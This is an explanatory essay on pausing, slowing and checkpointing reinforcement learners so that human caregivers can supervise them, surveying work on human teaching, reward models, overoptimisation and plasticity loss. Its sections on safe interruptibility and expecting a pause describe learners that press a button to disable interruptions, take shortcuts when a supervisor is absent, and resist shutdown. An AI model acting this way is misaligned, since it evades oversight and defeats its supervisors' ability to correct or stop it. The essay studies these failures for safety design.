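People watching a fast game often see what the player should have done only after the moment has passed. In *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021) let teachers go back. Their learner played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. A teacher could press a key to stop training, step back through up to 50 recent moments, choose one and take over the frog from there. The system also restored the learner's internal state from that moment, so this was a small-scale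 rollback to a checkpoint.

The teachers were 49 college students, most of whom knew nothing about reinforcement learning. Each had ten minutes and a limit of 5,000 moves, after which the learner continued training alone. The researchers ran this later training 30 times for each student. The learners scored an average of 41.0, compared with 26.4 for learners without a teacher. Computer teachers that had already learned the game did about as well as the students, with averages between 41.8 and 44.8, but they had to be available throughout training.

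Ten minutes of human advice therefore had a large effect. It is unknown how much the pausing contributed, because no group of students taught without it. The game also paused only while a student chose a moment at which to take control. It then ran in real time again, and any hesitation counted as an instruction to stand still.

Burn and colleagues also divided the students by how well their learners played at the end of the lesson. The learners that were behind at that point finished with the higher average, 42.2 against 39.3. The researchers suspect that the apparently worse teachers had led their frogs through more of the game, which helped the learners later. A supervisor who reviews lessons at a gate and judges each one by its immediate results might reject the more useful ones.

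Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, let teachers slow the game instead. Ten volunteers taught programs to play a small version of Pac-Man and to balance a pole on a moving cart. They could press a key to enter a "human interaction mode", which slowed the display until they could keep up. The system could also repeat a volunteer's last instruction, since a falling pole needs a push in the same direction for many frames. A full training run still took 60 to 90 minutes, even though volunteers were supposed to advise on only about 1% of steps.

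This experiment varied when teachers gave advice in Pac-Man, but it did not compare teaching at slow and normal speeds either. Advice early in training worked much better than advice spread throughout or saved for the end. If that holds for other learners, a developer with limited supervisor hours should run the learner slowly at first and speed it up later. Human teachers also outperformed a simulated teacher that always recommended the best move according to a single strategy. The simulated teacher marked other good moves as mistakes, whereas people accepted several strategies.

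A short delay may also make teaching more pleasant. Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, had people guide a learner through a maze in the video game Minecraft. One version carried out each instruction at once, while another stood still for two seconds first. In an earlier experiment, where teachers could see the whole maze, they rated the delayed version worst. When part of the maze was hidden, they rated the delayed and immediate versions about equally.

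With 24 participants and no hazards in the maze, the two versions also performed about equally well. With 30 participants and water that the learner had to avoid, the delayed version caused the least frustration but took much longer to train. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a short delay where the teacher cannot see everything, which is usually the case for a caregiver. But the delay came after each instruction, so it gave teachers time to plan the next one and did not help them react to what the learner had just done.

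### Correcting for slow reactions

A learner can also keep its speed and allow for people's late reactions. COACH, an algorithm from 2017, assumes that feedback refers to what the learner was doing a fixed number of steps earlier. Its designers set this delay to six steps, or 0.2 seconds. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues adapted the method to Minecraft and found that a delay of one step, just over a second, worked there. Their learner mastered simple tasks in 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

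The right delay depends on the person and the task, so the method can only be approximate. COACH therefore spreads the credit or blame over recent actions, with the largest share for the latest. A small error in the delay does little harm at ordinary speeds, but at S = 1,000, if reaction times vary by 0.3 seconds, the feedback could refer to anything in a five-minute stretch of learner time.

A learner that ignores the delay in feedback can lose the benefit of that feedback. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested this with simulated observers who told a program whether each move in a small maze had brought it closer to the goal. Prompt feedback made the program learn faster. When the feedback arrived up to two steps late and the program treated it as immediate, it did no better than a program without feedback. The researchers say treating late feedback this way can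 even have a negative effect.

The researchers' own program, DQN-TAMER, allows for several possible delays when it interprets feedback. It estimates separately what a person would approve of and what will earn points in the game, and it relies less on the approval estimate as training goes on. It outperformed the alternatives even when the researchers gave it the wrong probabilities for each delay. It also kept improving after the observer left, while a program that relied on the observer's feedback alone stagnated. But the observers were programs with short, simple delays, and the timing of people's feedback is less regular.

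Correcting for delayed feedback leaves another problem, because people tend to judge an action against the way the learner has been behaving. The COACH paper reports that they praise early successes and gradually stop once good behaviour becomes routine. Suppose a learner makes a clumsy attempt and becomes skilful before the praise arrives a second later. The program can attach the praise to the right attempt, but the supervisor would no longer praise such an attempt from the skilful learner.

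Arumugam and colleagues partly compensate by comparing how likely the learner is to take an action now with how likely it was to take that action when the person judged it. Feedback on an action the learner has since nearly abandoned then counts for little. This stops old feedback from having too much influence, but it doesn't provide the new feedback the learner needs.

### Letting a reward model answer

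The most common way to avoid waiting is to let a reward model score the learner while people work at their own pace. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran three processes in parallel, so none had to wait for another. In the first, the learner practised to raise its score from the reward model. In the second, people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the learner and chose the clip they preferred from each pair. The third updated the reward model to fit their choices.

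The clips also solve the problem of late reactions. A person's choice refers to two recordings, so there is no doubt about which behaviour the person has judged, however long the answer takes. Each choice is called a label. To learn from the labels, the reward model gives each clip a total score, R, and uses the scores to predict the choice:

probability of choosing clip 1 = e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

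If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If clip 1 is one point ahead, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the labels better.

People labelling clips for the standard tasks typically spent three to five seconds on each pair. The last three behaviours in the table had no ready-made score, and the researchers taught those themselves.

| Task | Human labels | Result |
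|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Varied widely, with a failure on the first level of Qbert |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Learned in under an hour |
| A two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Succeeded for much of the time |

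People judged less than 1% of what the learners did. Christiano and colleagues estimate that the reward model reduced the need for human interaction by a factor of roughly 1,000. On tasks this simple, that reduction would offset a speed ratio of 1,000. Teaching a learner to be kind or honest would probably take many more labels, and one-second clips would often leave out what a person needed to know to judge the behavior.

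The case against waiting is mainly practical. In some earlier methods, a program learned only while its trainer was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues considered this infeasible for games that take thousands of hours of experience to learn. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) limit *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to methods that do not make the learner wait, and call this key to practicality and efficiency. They do not argue that a person who answers live teaches worse.

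Even with a reward model, the learner still depends partly on when people work. One simulated robot made irregular progress because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule. In the Atari games, contractors also worked at uneven rates, which may have produced too many labels for some situations and too few for others. A developer could reduce this problem by slowing the learner whenever labelling slows, so that the number of labels per hour of learner time stays about the same.

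### When the learner outruns the reward model

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have labelled. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the labels at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learners then learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had been trained only on beginners' play and had captured only part of what makes good play.

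Early teaching was enough in Frogger and worked best in Pac-Man because the game score continued to guide the learner after the teacher had finished. In the Pong experiment, the learner had only the reward model to guide it. Training an AI to have good values is closer to Pong, since nobody has written a program that accurately scores goodness, so supervisors have to keep teaching after the first few weeks.

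Researchers call this kind of failure overoptimisation. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it without paying for large numbers of human labels, by using a large reward model in place of people and training a smaller one to imitate it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the typical pattern in language models. As training continues, the reward model's scores keep rising, while the quality of the answers, as people judge it, levels off or falls.

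Ackermann and colleagues trace this to the learner's own progress. People compare answers from an early version of the learner, and the reward model learns to score answers of that kind. Training then changes the learner's answers. Even unlimited labels for the early version may not solve this, because a reward model always simplifies human judgement, and the simplification that best fits the old answers may fit the new ones poorly.

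One proposal is to reweight the old labels. A comparison counts for more if the current model is more likely than the early model to produce the two answers in it. For example, if each answer has become three times as likely, the comparison counts nine times as much. After a certain number of updates, the developer retrains the reward model with new weights. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this method gave better results than standard training, without any new labels.

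Reweighting cannot replace a supervisor for long. It relies on answers the early model gave, and a learner that has changed a lot may behave in ways that rarely appear in those answers. A few old comparisons then get very large weights, and the result depends heavily on them. Reweighting could allow more time between reviews, but it would work worst after the largest changes, when supervisors most need to know what the learner is doing.

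Developers usually also subtract points when a model's answers become very different from those people labelled in an earlier version. This keeps the learner producing answers that the reward model can score fairly accurately. The penalty works somewhat like the limit on behavioural change in a gating loop, except that the learner never stops. But it also discourages good changes, so the learner cannot develop far until people label a newer version's answers.

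### How fresh the labels need to be

No experiment has found an interval between labels that would suit every learner. The most informative comparison is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a nine-billion-parameter language model and varied how often it received labels for its latest answers. In the first schedule, all the labels were for the original model's answers. The second switched to a newer version of the model after every 25,600 labels. The third updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 labels.

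Both schedules with fresh labels did much better than the one without. The researchers note that periodic labelling helps more as the periods get shorter, but frequent retraining from scratch soon takes too much computation. Small updates after every 64 labels avoid this problem.

A fourth version also chose pairs of answers for which the reward model was most uncertain about the preference. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched what the first schedule achieved with 200,000. Part of this tenfold reduction in labels came from the choice of pairs rather than from fresh labels. A larger reward model trained on real human feedback stood in for people in the experiment. It answered instantly and, unlike human labellers, never got tired.

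That matters because the language model has to wait for all 64 labels on a batch of answers before its next update. With simulated people the wait is negligible. If a real person needed one minute to compare two answers, a single labeller would spend 333 hours on 20,000 comparisons, or more than eight working weeks. If 64 people each took one comparison from every batch, the learner would wait only about five hours in total.

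Extra labellers shorten the wait here because the comparisons within a batch don't depend on one another. They would help less where one person has to follow a long conversation or get to know a learner over several days. Slowing the learner can help most in live teaching of that kind.

Asghari and colleagues found that, even with fresh labels, earlier methods that updated continually improved for a while and then collapsed. They solved this by adding a small positive amount to each learning signal. Returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to make each update smaller, worked less well. A learner that gets worse is therefore not necessarily learning too fast.

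Evidence from working products also suggests that old labels don't cover everything. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models whose developers kept adding new batches of human preferences to the reward model. It reports that each new batch consistently improved the reward model's performance on that batch but did little for earlier ones. Batches may differ because topics changed, so this result does not measure how quickly a learner makes its labels obsolete. Still, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends repeated data collection when a model begins to produce unusual answers.

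The supervisor's picture of the learner can also go out of date. People often judge a choice partly by what they think the learner will be able to do next. For example, they may think a shortcut along a cliff is sensible for a skilled robot but reckless for a clumsy one. In an experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a single video about the learner's abilities significantly changed people's preferences. The paper recommends collecting preferences throughout training and showing people examples of the current learner's behaviour. The examples have to be representative, or whoever selects them can steer people's preferences.

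Such a briefing would be useful at a gate. If a learner has gone through months of experience since the last review, its caregiver may still be teaching it based on how it behaved then. The caregiver could correct this by watching a few minutes of its typical recent behaviour before giving any new feedback, though the learner would have to wait.

Developers can stop the learner occasionally, rather than after every action or never. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that many training systems for language models already use data from slightly older versions of the model, on the assumption that nearly current data is good enough. A developer could treat human labels the same way. The learner would run on its reward model while its behaviour stayed close to what people had recently judged, and stop for new labels once its behaviour had moved too far from that. If labellers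 were plentiful and the learner was changing slowly, it might rarely stop.

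## Whether a paused learner resumes unchanged

Every way of stopping a learner, from a nightly gate to an occasional halt for new labels, relies on the stop itself doing no harm. The argument that it does none has four premises:

1. The system saves the learner's whole state.
2. Nothing relevant changes during the pause.
3. The placing of the pauses does not bias what the learner learns.
4. The learner does not change its behaviour because it expects pauses.

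If all four hold, the learner should develop as it would have without pauses. Engineers can already save and restore a learner exactly, though doing so has drawbacks. The rest of the argument depends more on the learner's surroundings and on what supervisors do when they stop it.

### Saving the whole state

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights are enough to use a finished network, but a program needs other saved information too if it is to continue training.

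Most importantly, it needs the state of the optimiser, the part of the learning algorithm that decides how far to move each weight. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. One, m, averages the recent gradients, which give the direction and strength of the change that each lesson calls for. The other, v, averages their squares. Leaving out small corrections, each update moves the weight by

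learning rate × m ÷ √v.

Suppose a weight's gradients have been alternating between +1 and −1. Then m is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. If the saved file lacks m and v, Adam computes them from the first new gradient, g, alone. It sets m to g and v to g², so the ratio m/√v is +1 or −1 and the weight moves by the full learning rate. Every other weight does the same, so the learner changes abruptly on its first update after the pause.

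The program also needs its place in the training data, its place in any schedule that changes the learning rate, and the state of its random number generators. Many reinforcement learners reuse a store of recent experiences, which must be saved too. For a brain-like learner, the full state would include whatever it was thinking when it stopped, such as the first half of a sentence someone was saying to it.

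*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that its developers could stop and restart exactly. Its checkpoints include both of the Adam optimizer's running averages, the number of documents the model has read from each source, the state of the generator that picks the next source, and any text loaded but not yet used. Engineering problems split the run of 80,957 updates into seven segments. After each break, the team went back to the latest checkpoint and repeated some updates from the previous segment. They checked the restart by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if a single bit of the state changes.

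Such exactness is unusual because computers round their results. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and 100 again when it adds another 0.4. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the type of chip, how many chips share the work and which software they run. A learner that resumes on different machines can therefore end up with slightly different weights after the same lesson.

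AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to training models on the company's chips, explains that fixing the random seeds adds little overhead but does not fix the order of the arithmetic. Fixing that order slows training and generally requires the same number of chips, division of work and software versions each time. AMD recommends doing so for debugging but not for production runs.

Donaghy and colleagues wanted identical results even on different kinds of hardware, and their model trained about five times more slowly than an optimised standard version. A gated learner would slow down less overall. In the earlier example with S = 1,000 and a ten-minute review after each learner-day, computing five times more slowly would lengthen an eighteen-year childhood from 52 days to about 78, because the learner spends most of that time waiting for its reviewers.

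Without exact arithmetic, the effect of a rounding difference depends on when it occurs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image-recognition networks on the same data in the same order, but slightly altered one network in each pair. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions. The same small changes had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large changes mattered.

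The two networks in a pair reached similar accuracy but represented images differently internally. Sensitivity can also return when a trained network starts on something new. Kwok and colleagues found that some language models became more sensitive to disturbances during later training on a specific task if they had first trained longer on general text. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) reports that repeated runs of small language models with the same seed usually differed only slightly in how well they predicted text, but in one less stable setup, rounding could determine whether a run stalled.

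Divergence through rounding does not make a pause harmful, because two learners that never pause can also diverge this way. Training without pauses could therefore produce a range of possible learners. A resumed learner within that range has lost nothing, and there is no obvious reason why rounding should favour bad outcomes.

If supervisors roll a young learner back to an approved checkpoint and run the same lessons again, they may get a different learner, and what they observed the first time may not apply to it. Yudkowsky's flight recorder depends on exact arithmetic for the same reason.

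A perfect copy of a learner can also preserve faults in it. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues warn in *OpGuard* that software bugs and hardware glitches can corrupt a training run and go unnoticed until much later. By then, the most recent checkpoints may all contain the damage, so developers need to keep some much older ones.

### What changes during the pause

A fixed collection of text is the easiest training environment to pause. In the Open-1B run, the order of the text depended only on the starting seed and the files, so the next passage would have been the same after a year's pause. The same is true of a simulation that stops when the learner does.

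In a household, people carry on during the pause. Suppose a robot tidies the living room and then stops for an hour, while a child empties a box of toys onto the floor. When the robot resumes, its last memory is of tidying and its next observation is of a mess. If its program treats these as consecutive moments, it may learn that tidying makes a mess. A learner that trades shares has the same problem. After an hour's pause, prices reflect news it has not seen, and other traders may have accepted offers it left open.

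Even a small unexpected change can make a learner fail if it has practised in only one setting. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained two programs to cross a bridge over a lake of lava, then moved the bridge by one square. Each program could earn up to 50 points for reaching the goal and lost a point for every step. After a million steps of practice, they averaged −72.5 and −78.5 on the altered map. Some ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. These programs had never seen the bridge move and could not learn during the test, so a robot trained in a busy home should cope better. But the result is a reason to avoid restarting a learner in the middle of a practised movement.

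The safest remedy is for the program to tell the learner how long it was stopped and to avoid treating what happened in the meantime as a result of the learner's last action. A camera could also record the room during the pause. At S = 1,000, a learner able to take in video at full speed could watch a ten-minute recording in 0.6 seconds before it moved again. It would learn from the recording, so supervisors would have to count the viewing towards the next review.

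Gap markers cannot replace missed contact with a caregiver. Missing that contact may matter more during a sensitive period, when certain experiences have an unusually lasting effect.

### Pauses that teach the wrong lesson

Supervisors usually have a reason for stopping a learner when they do, and this can distort what it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1.0 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and a supervisor then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside.

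A completed outdoor trip earns the robot 1.0 and an aborted one earns 0, so if the supervisor aborts half of the trips, the average is 0.5. Indoor work earns 0.6, so the robot comes to prefer it, although outdoor work is more important and the supervisor never meant to discourage it. The same thing happens whenever the supervisor aborts more than 40% of the outdoor trips.

If the supervisor can freeze the robot under a cover and let it finish when the rain stops, the trip earns its full 1.0 and the bias disappears. But the freeze must also stop the clock used to discount the learner's rewards. Most reinforcement learners discount later rewards, so a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. If the clock kept running at a discount of 1% per second, a ten-minute freeze would reduce a reward of 1.0 to 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.002, and the robot would avoid outdoor trips almost as strongly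 as if the supervisor had aborted them.

Sometimes the robot cannot finish, perhaps because someone else has fetched the box. The program can then estimate what the trip would have earned. Researchers developed this method for time limits. Reinforcement learners usually practise in episodes, which are separate attempts at a task, and programmers often cut an episode short to start a new one. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that learners do worse if their programs treat such a cut-off as a real ending. They use a different learning target in each case:

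- after a real ending, target = r;
- after a cut-off, target = r + γ × v(s′).

Here r is the latest reward, γ is the discount per step, and v(s′) is the program's estimate of the reward still available from the state where the learner stopped. With this method, a simulated one-legged robot that practised for only 200 steps at a time learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

Common tools now distinguish a real ending from a cut-off. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for practice environments, gives the example of a race. A driver that treats the last lap as a real ending learns to race for exactly that many laps, while one that treats it as a cut-off learns to drive as if the race would continue. *rl-triton* (2026), a library for fast training on graphics chips, also assigns a value of zero after a real ending and an estimated value after a cut-off.

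| What happens on half of the outdoor trips | Recorded value of those trips | Outdoor average | Robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot finishes without a stop | 1.0 | 1.0 | Outdoor work |
| The supervisor aborts the trip | 0 | 0.5 | Indoor work |
| The supervisor aborts it, and the program estimates the rest | About 1.0 | About 1.0 | Outdoor work |
| The robot freezes and finishes later | 1.0 | 1.0 | Outdoor work |
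| The robot freezes for ten minutes with the reward clock running | 0.002 | 0.5 | Indoor work |

The estimate works here because the robot finishes the other half of its trips, which provide a rough measure of what a finished trip is worth. If the supervisor aborted every trip, the estimate would be only a guess.

Rollbacks can cause the opposite bias. Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting interrupted experiences from a learner's history is also likely to distort what it learns. For example, a shortcut might earn 1 point seven times out of ten and otherwise end in a crash that loses 5 points, for an average loss of 0.8 points. If supervisors return the learner to an earlier checkpoint after every crash, its history contains only the successes, and it learns to value the shortcut at 1 point. A supervisor who rolls a learner back therefore needs to teach it about the accident in some other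 way, such as with a recording or a deliberate penalty.

### Safe interruptibility

Freezing a learner does not help in some emergencies. A robot about to run someone over has to brake or turn away at once, and people will not want it to finish the manoeuvre later. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learner that people could interrupt many times without teaching it to avoid interruptions or to seek them. They call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, its own choices become as good as those of an ideal learner that expects no further interruptions.

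"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes interrupting a robot by temporarily replacing its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, with another policy such as "go back inside". When someone presses the button to interrupt a trip outdoors, the robot then records that it chose a different action, rather than that the world makes outdoor trips fail.

Whether this removes the bias depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two simple algorithms that keep a table of how much reward to expect after each action in each situation. After every action, they move the relevant entry towards a target:

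- Q-learning: r + γ × the value of the best next action;
- Sarsa: r + γ × the value of the next action the learner actually takes.

Suppose the robot has just stepped outside, which earns no reward. From there, fetching the box is worth 1.0 and going back empty-handed is worth 0. Let γ be 1. The supervisor presses the button and the robot goes back in. Q-learning uses the best next action, so its target for stepping outside is still 1.0. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, so its target is 0. If the supervisor interrupts half the trips, Sarsa's estimate settles at about 0.5, and the robot stays indoors because that is worth 0.6.

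Sarsa needs only a small change to become safely interruptible. During an interruption, the program calculates the target from an action the robot's own policy would have chosen. The robot would normally have fetched the box, so the target returns to about 1.0. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes the general idea as updating the learner as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

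The mathematical guarantee requires a learner to keep trying every action in every situation, and a button that always worked might prevent it from ever finding out what happens after the point where it is stopped. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail sometimes. In one of their schedules, the chance that it works on the nth visit to a situation can be 1 − 1/√n, which is 50% on the fourth visit, 90% on the hundredth and 99% on the ten-thousandth. Other settings make early failures rarer but do not eliminate them. No caregiver should accept an emergency stop that fails on purpose, least of all early in training. Freezing and resuming avoids the problem, because the learner eventually finds out what comes next.

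The guarantee also covers only the long run, and a childhood may end before the bias has faded. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct, but during an upbringing, a supervisor may stop the learner because it has learned to enjoy something cruel. A safely interruptible learner learns nothing from being stopped, so the supervisor has to correct it through separate feedback.

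Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether every algorithm could easily gain this property. Their example was policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without keeping a table of values. Developers commonly train language models with methods from this family.

Learners that work together add a further difficulty. If a supervisor stops one of two robots carrying a table, the other may learn that its partner is unreliable. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to groups of learners.

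Leike and colleagues built a small test of safe interruptibility. A learner crosses a warehouse, losing a point per step and gaining 50 at the goal. On the direct route, it has a 50% chance of being stopped until the episode ends, and it keeps losing points while stopped. A detour leads to a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, gives scores of 42 for the direct route without an interruption and 38 for the detour.

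An interrupted attempt lasts 100 steps and scores −100, so the direct route averages (42 − 100) ÷ 2 = −29. A learner that only maximizes points should therefore press the button. A2C, which learns from the actions it actually takes, did so. Rainbow, a more elaborate relative of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts. But this happened only after the researchers changed Rainbow's code to record the action the interruption imposed instead of the one Rainbow had proposed, a detail that a developer could easily get wrong.

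The interruption in the warehouse is also closer to an abort than to a pause, since the learner loses points throughout and never finishes. If it had stood still without losing points and then continued to the goal, it would have scored 42 every time on the direct route and had no reason to press the button.

### Expecting a pause

A capable learner may predict a pause and act on the prediction. Orseau and Armstrong left scheduled interruptions, such as an hour every night at 2 a.m., as an open problem. A gate that closes after every learner-day is also a scheduled interruption. They wanted the learner to accept the stop and also prepare for it to minimize disruption to its current tasks, which they thought might require a completely different solution.

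Knowing about a cut-off can change behaviour even in a program with no aversion to stopping. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, a jump earns a point but lands the learner in a trap where it loses a point at every later step. A learner that knows how much time is left can wait and jump at the last moment, so the episode ends before it loses any points. Their simulated hopping robot similarly threw itself forward and fell over as time ran out. These tricks work only because nothing after the cut-off counts. If the program counts the later losses, the jump is no longer worthwhile.

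A learner may also behave differently when it expects someone to check. In another of Leike and colleagues' tests, taking a shortcut lost points only when a supervisor was present. Both programs could tell whether the supervisor was there, and both took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. A learner that can predict its reviews might behave best just before them, so supervisors should sample its behavior from the whole period since the last gate.

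A learner with goals in the outside world may also resist being paused. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopaedia entry on AI alignment, explains that an agent will by default resist being switched off if it understands that this would leave its goals less fulfilled. The entry's goal is an agent that people can safely suspend to disk as well as shut down. A pause sets the agent back less than a permanent shutdown, but it can still make the agent miss a deadline. Saving the agent's state perfectly does not prevent resistance, because the resistance comes before the pause.

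### Starting again on new lessons

Supervisors will often want to change the lessons at a gate, especially after a rollback. The learner may then forget old skills or struggle to acquire new ones. Both problems come from training rather than the pause, but they affect how well the learner can continue afterward.

A learner forgets because new lessons change weights that earlier skills depend on. A robot that spends a month learning to cook may become worse at folding clothes. Mixing some old lessons into the new ones reduces forgetting.

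Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn anything new. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports it in programs that cycled through a series of Atari games. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) shows it across a wide range of networks and algorithms, in image recognition and reinforcement learning. With standard methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning, until they did no better than a network with very few layers.

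Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in language models in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They used eight models with between 5 million and 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual words. The researchers trained each model on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

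At first, studying other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model became slower at it. The decline began immediately after the first cycle in the two smallest models, but only after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted a formula to the point where decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269.

T is the number of 5-billion-token lessons, and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 lessons, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits an earlier finding that models of about that size became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion tokens of training. However, the largest model tested had 314 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation, and the effect was small enough that differences between the languages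 often hid it.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models on all eight languages mixed together, and these declined too, so sudden changes of subject were not the only cause. The 27-million-parameter model became slower than at its first test after 475 billion tokens of mixed text, compared with 320 billion when trained on one language at a time. Abrupt changes may speed up the decline, so a supervisor who has the choice should probably introduce new lessons gradually.

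Researchers do not agree on why networks lose the ability to learn new tasks. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that in one model more than 95% of the units in a single layer had become nearly inactive, but the model with the most severe decline showed no steady increase in inactive units. Prakash, He and colleagues, in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, connect the failure to the network's condition when a new task begins. Training changes the network's weights in directions that reduce the error, and just before a network fails to learn a new task, most of the useful directions have vanished.

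Resetting inactive units, adding small random changes to the weights and preventing the weights from growing too large may preserve a learner's ability to learn. These treatments also change the learner, so it needs another review, as it would after any other correction.

Resuming training exactly where it stopped may even be undesirable when the training data changes. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser for each language because averages built up on the old data can make training on the new data unstable. They also started each language with a low learning rate and raised it gradually, which avoids the sudden disruption that a missing optimiser state would otherwise cause.

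Their Vietnamese test would work well at a gate. Supervisors could teach a copy of the learner something unfamiliar, time it and discard the copy. If the copy learned much more slowly than earlier copies did at previous gates, later corrections to the learner might not work. Supervisors could then return to an older checkpoint, which still has the plasticity the learner had then. However, most of these results come from conventional neural networks, and a brain-like algorithm might lose plasticity sooner, later or not at all.

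### When the argument holds

The argument that a paused learner resumes unchanged works best for a learner in a simulation that stops with it. Developers have to save everything that affects the next update. They also have to time pauses independently of what the learner is doing, or let it finish whatever they interrupted. No reward or penalty may build up during the pause, and the learner must have nothing to gain by preparing for the pause or preventing it. The same lessons have to continue afterward.

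In a real home, developers can expect at most that a pause will do little harm. It should be short relative to how quickly the home changes, and it should begin when the learner's hands are empty. The learner also needs a signal that time has passed. Even in a simulation, the argument that a paused learner resumes unchanged doesn't cover aborted tasks or selective rollbacks, because they change the experience it learns from.

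Developers can test in simulation whether a paused learner resumes unchanged. From one checkpoint, they could run twenty copies with pauses and twenty without, giving each copy a different random seed. If the paused copies vary in behavior about as much as the unpaused ones, and the two groups have similar averages, the pauses had no effect that the tests could detect. The tests should include behavior just before a pause, since a learner that has come to expect interruptions may behave normally the rest of the time.

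## Waiting, missed contact and sensitive periods in a slowed childhood

A learner can resume exactly where it stopped and still have missed something from the people around it. How much it misses depends mainly on whether developers pause it or leave it running while those people are busy.

### One minute without an answer

Suppose a learner at S = 1,000 controls a robot in a playroom. It knocks over a toddler's tower of blocks and asks its caregiver, "Is she angry with me?" The caregiver thinks about how to explain and answers a minute later.

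Unless it is paused, a learner running 1,000 times faster than its caregiver has to wait for each response. One minute for the caregiver is 16 hours and 40 minutes for the learner. A two-second sob lasts over half an hour, during which the caregiver's face hardly seems to move. The learner keeps thinking while it waits and, unless a gate prevents it, keeps learning. If an answer takes a minute, the learner has had a whole waking day to settle the question for itself.

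If the system pauses the learner as soon as it asks a question, the answer comes immediately in the learner's time. The learner notices only that the toddler has jumped from the floor to the caregiver's lap. The system has to keep the learner paused until the caregiver finishes speaking, then play the answer back at the learner's speed. Otherwise even a short sentence would take the learner hours to hear.

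Throttling shortens the wait but doesn't remove it. At S = 10, the one-minute wait lasts ten minutes for the learner. To make it last two seconds, a developer would have to run the learner at a thirtieth of human speed, and real-world events would then pass thirty times faster for the learner than for a person. A cup that takes half a second to fall would hit the floor in a sixtieth of a second of learner time, and a grandparent's hour-long visit would last two minutes.

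| During the caregiver's minute | Learner time | The room, from the learner's side |
|---|---|---|
| It waits at S = 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | Almost motionless |
| It waits at S = 10 | 10 minutes | Very slow |
| It waits at S = 1/30 | 2 seconds | Too fast to follow |
| The system pauses it | None | Jumps ahead by a minute |

Pausing the learner for every question takes a lot of time. If it asks 100 questions per day of learner time and each answer takes a minute, answering them all over an eighteen-year childhood takes nearly 11,000 hours. Caregivers working in shifts round the clock would need about 15 months, and one caregiver with a 40-hour week would need more than five years. A developer would therefore want to know which answers have to be prompt.

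### How quickly babies expect an answer

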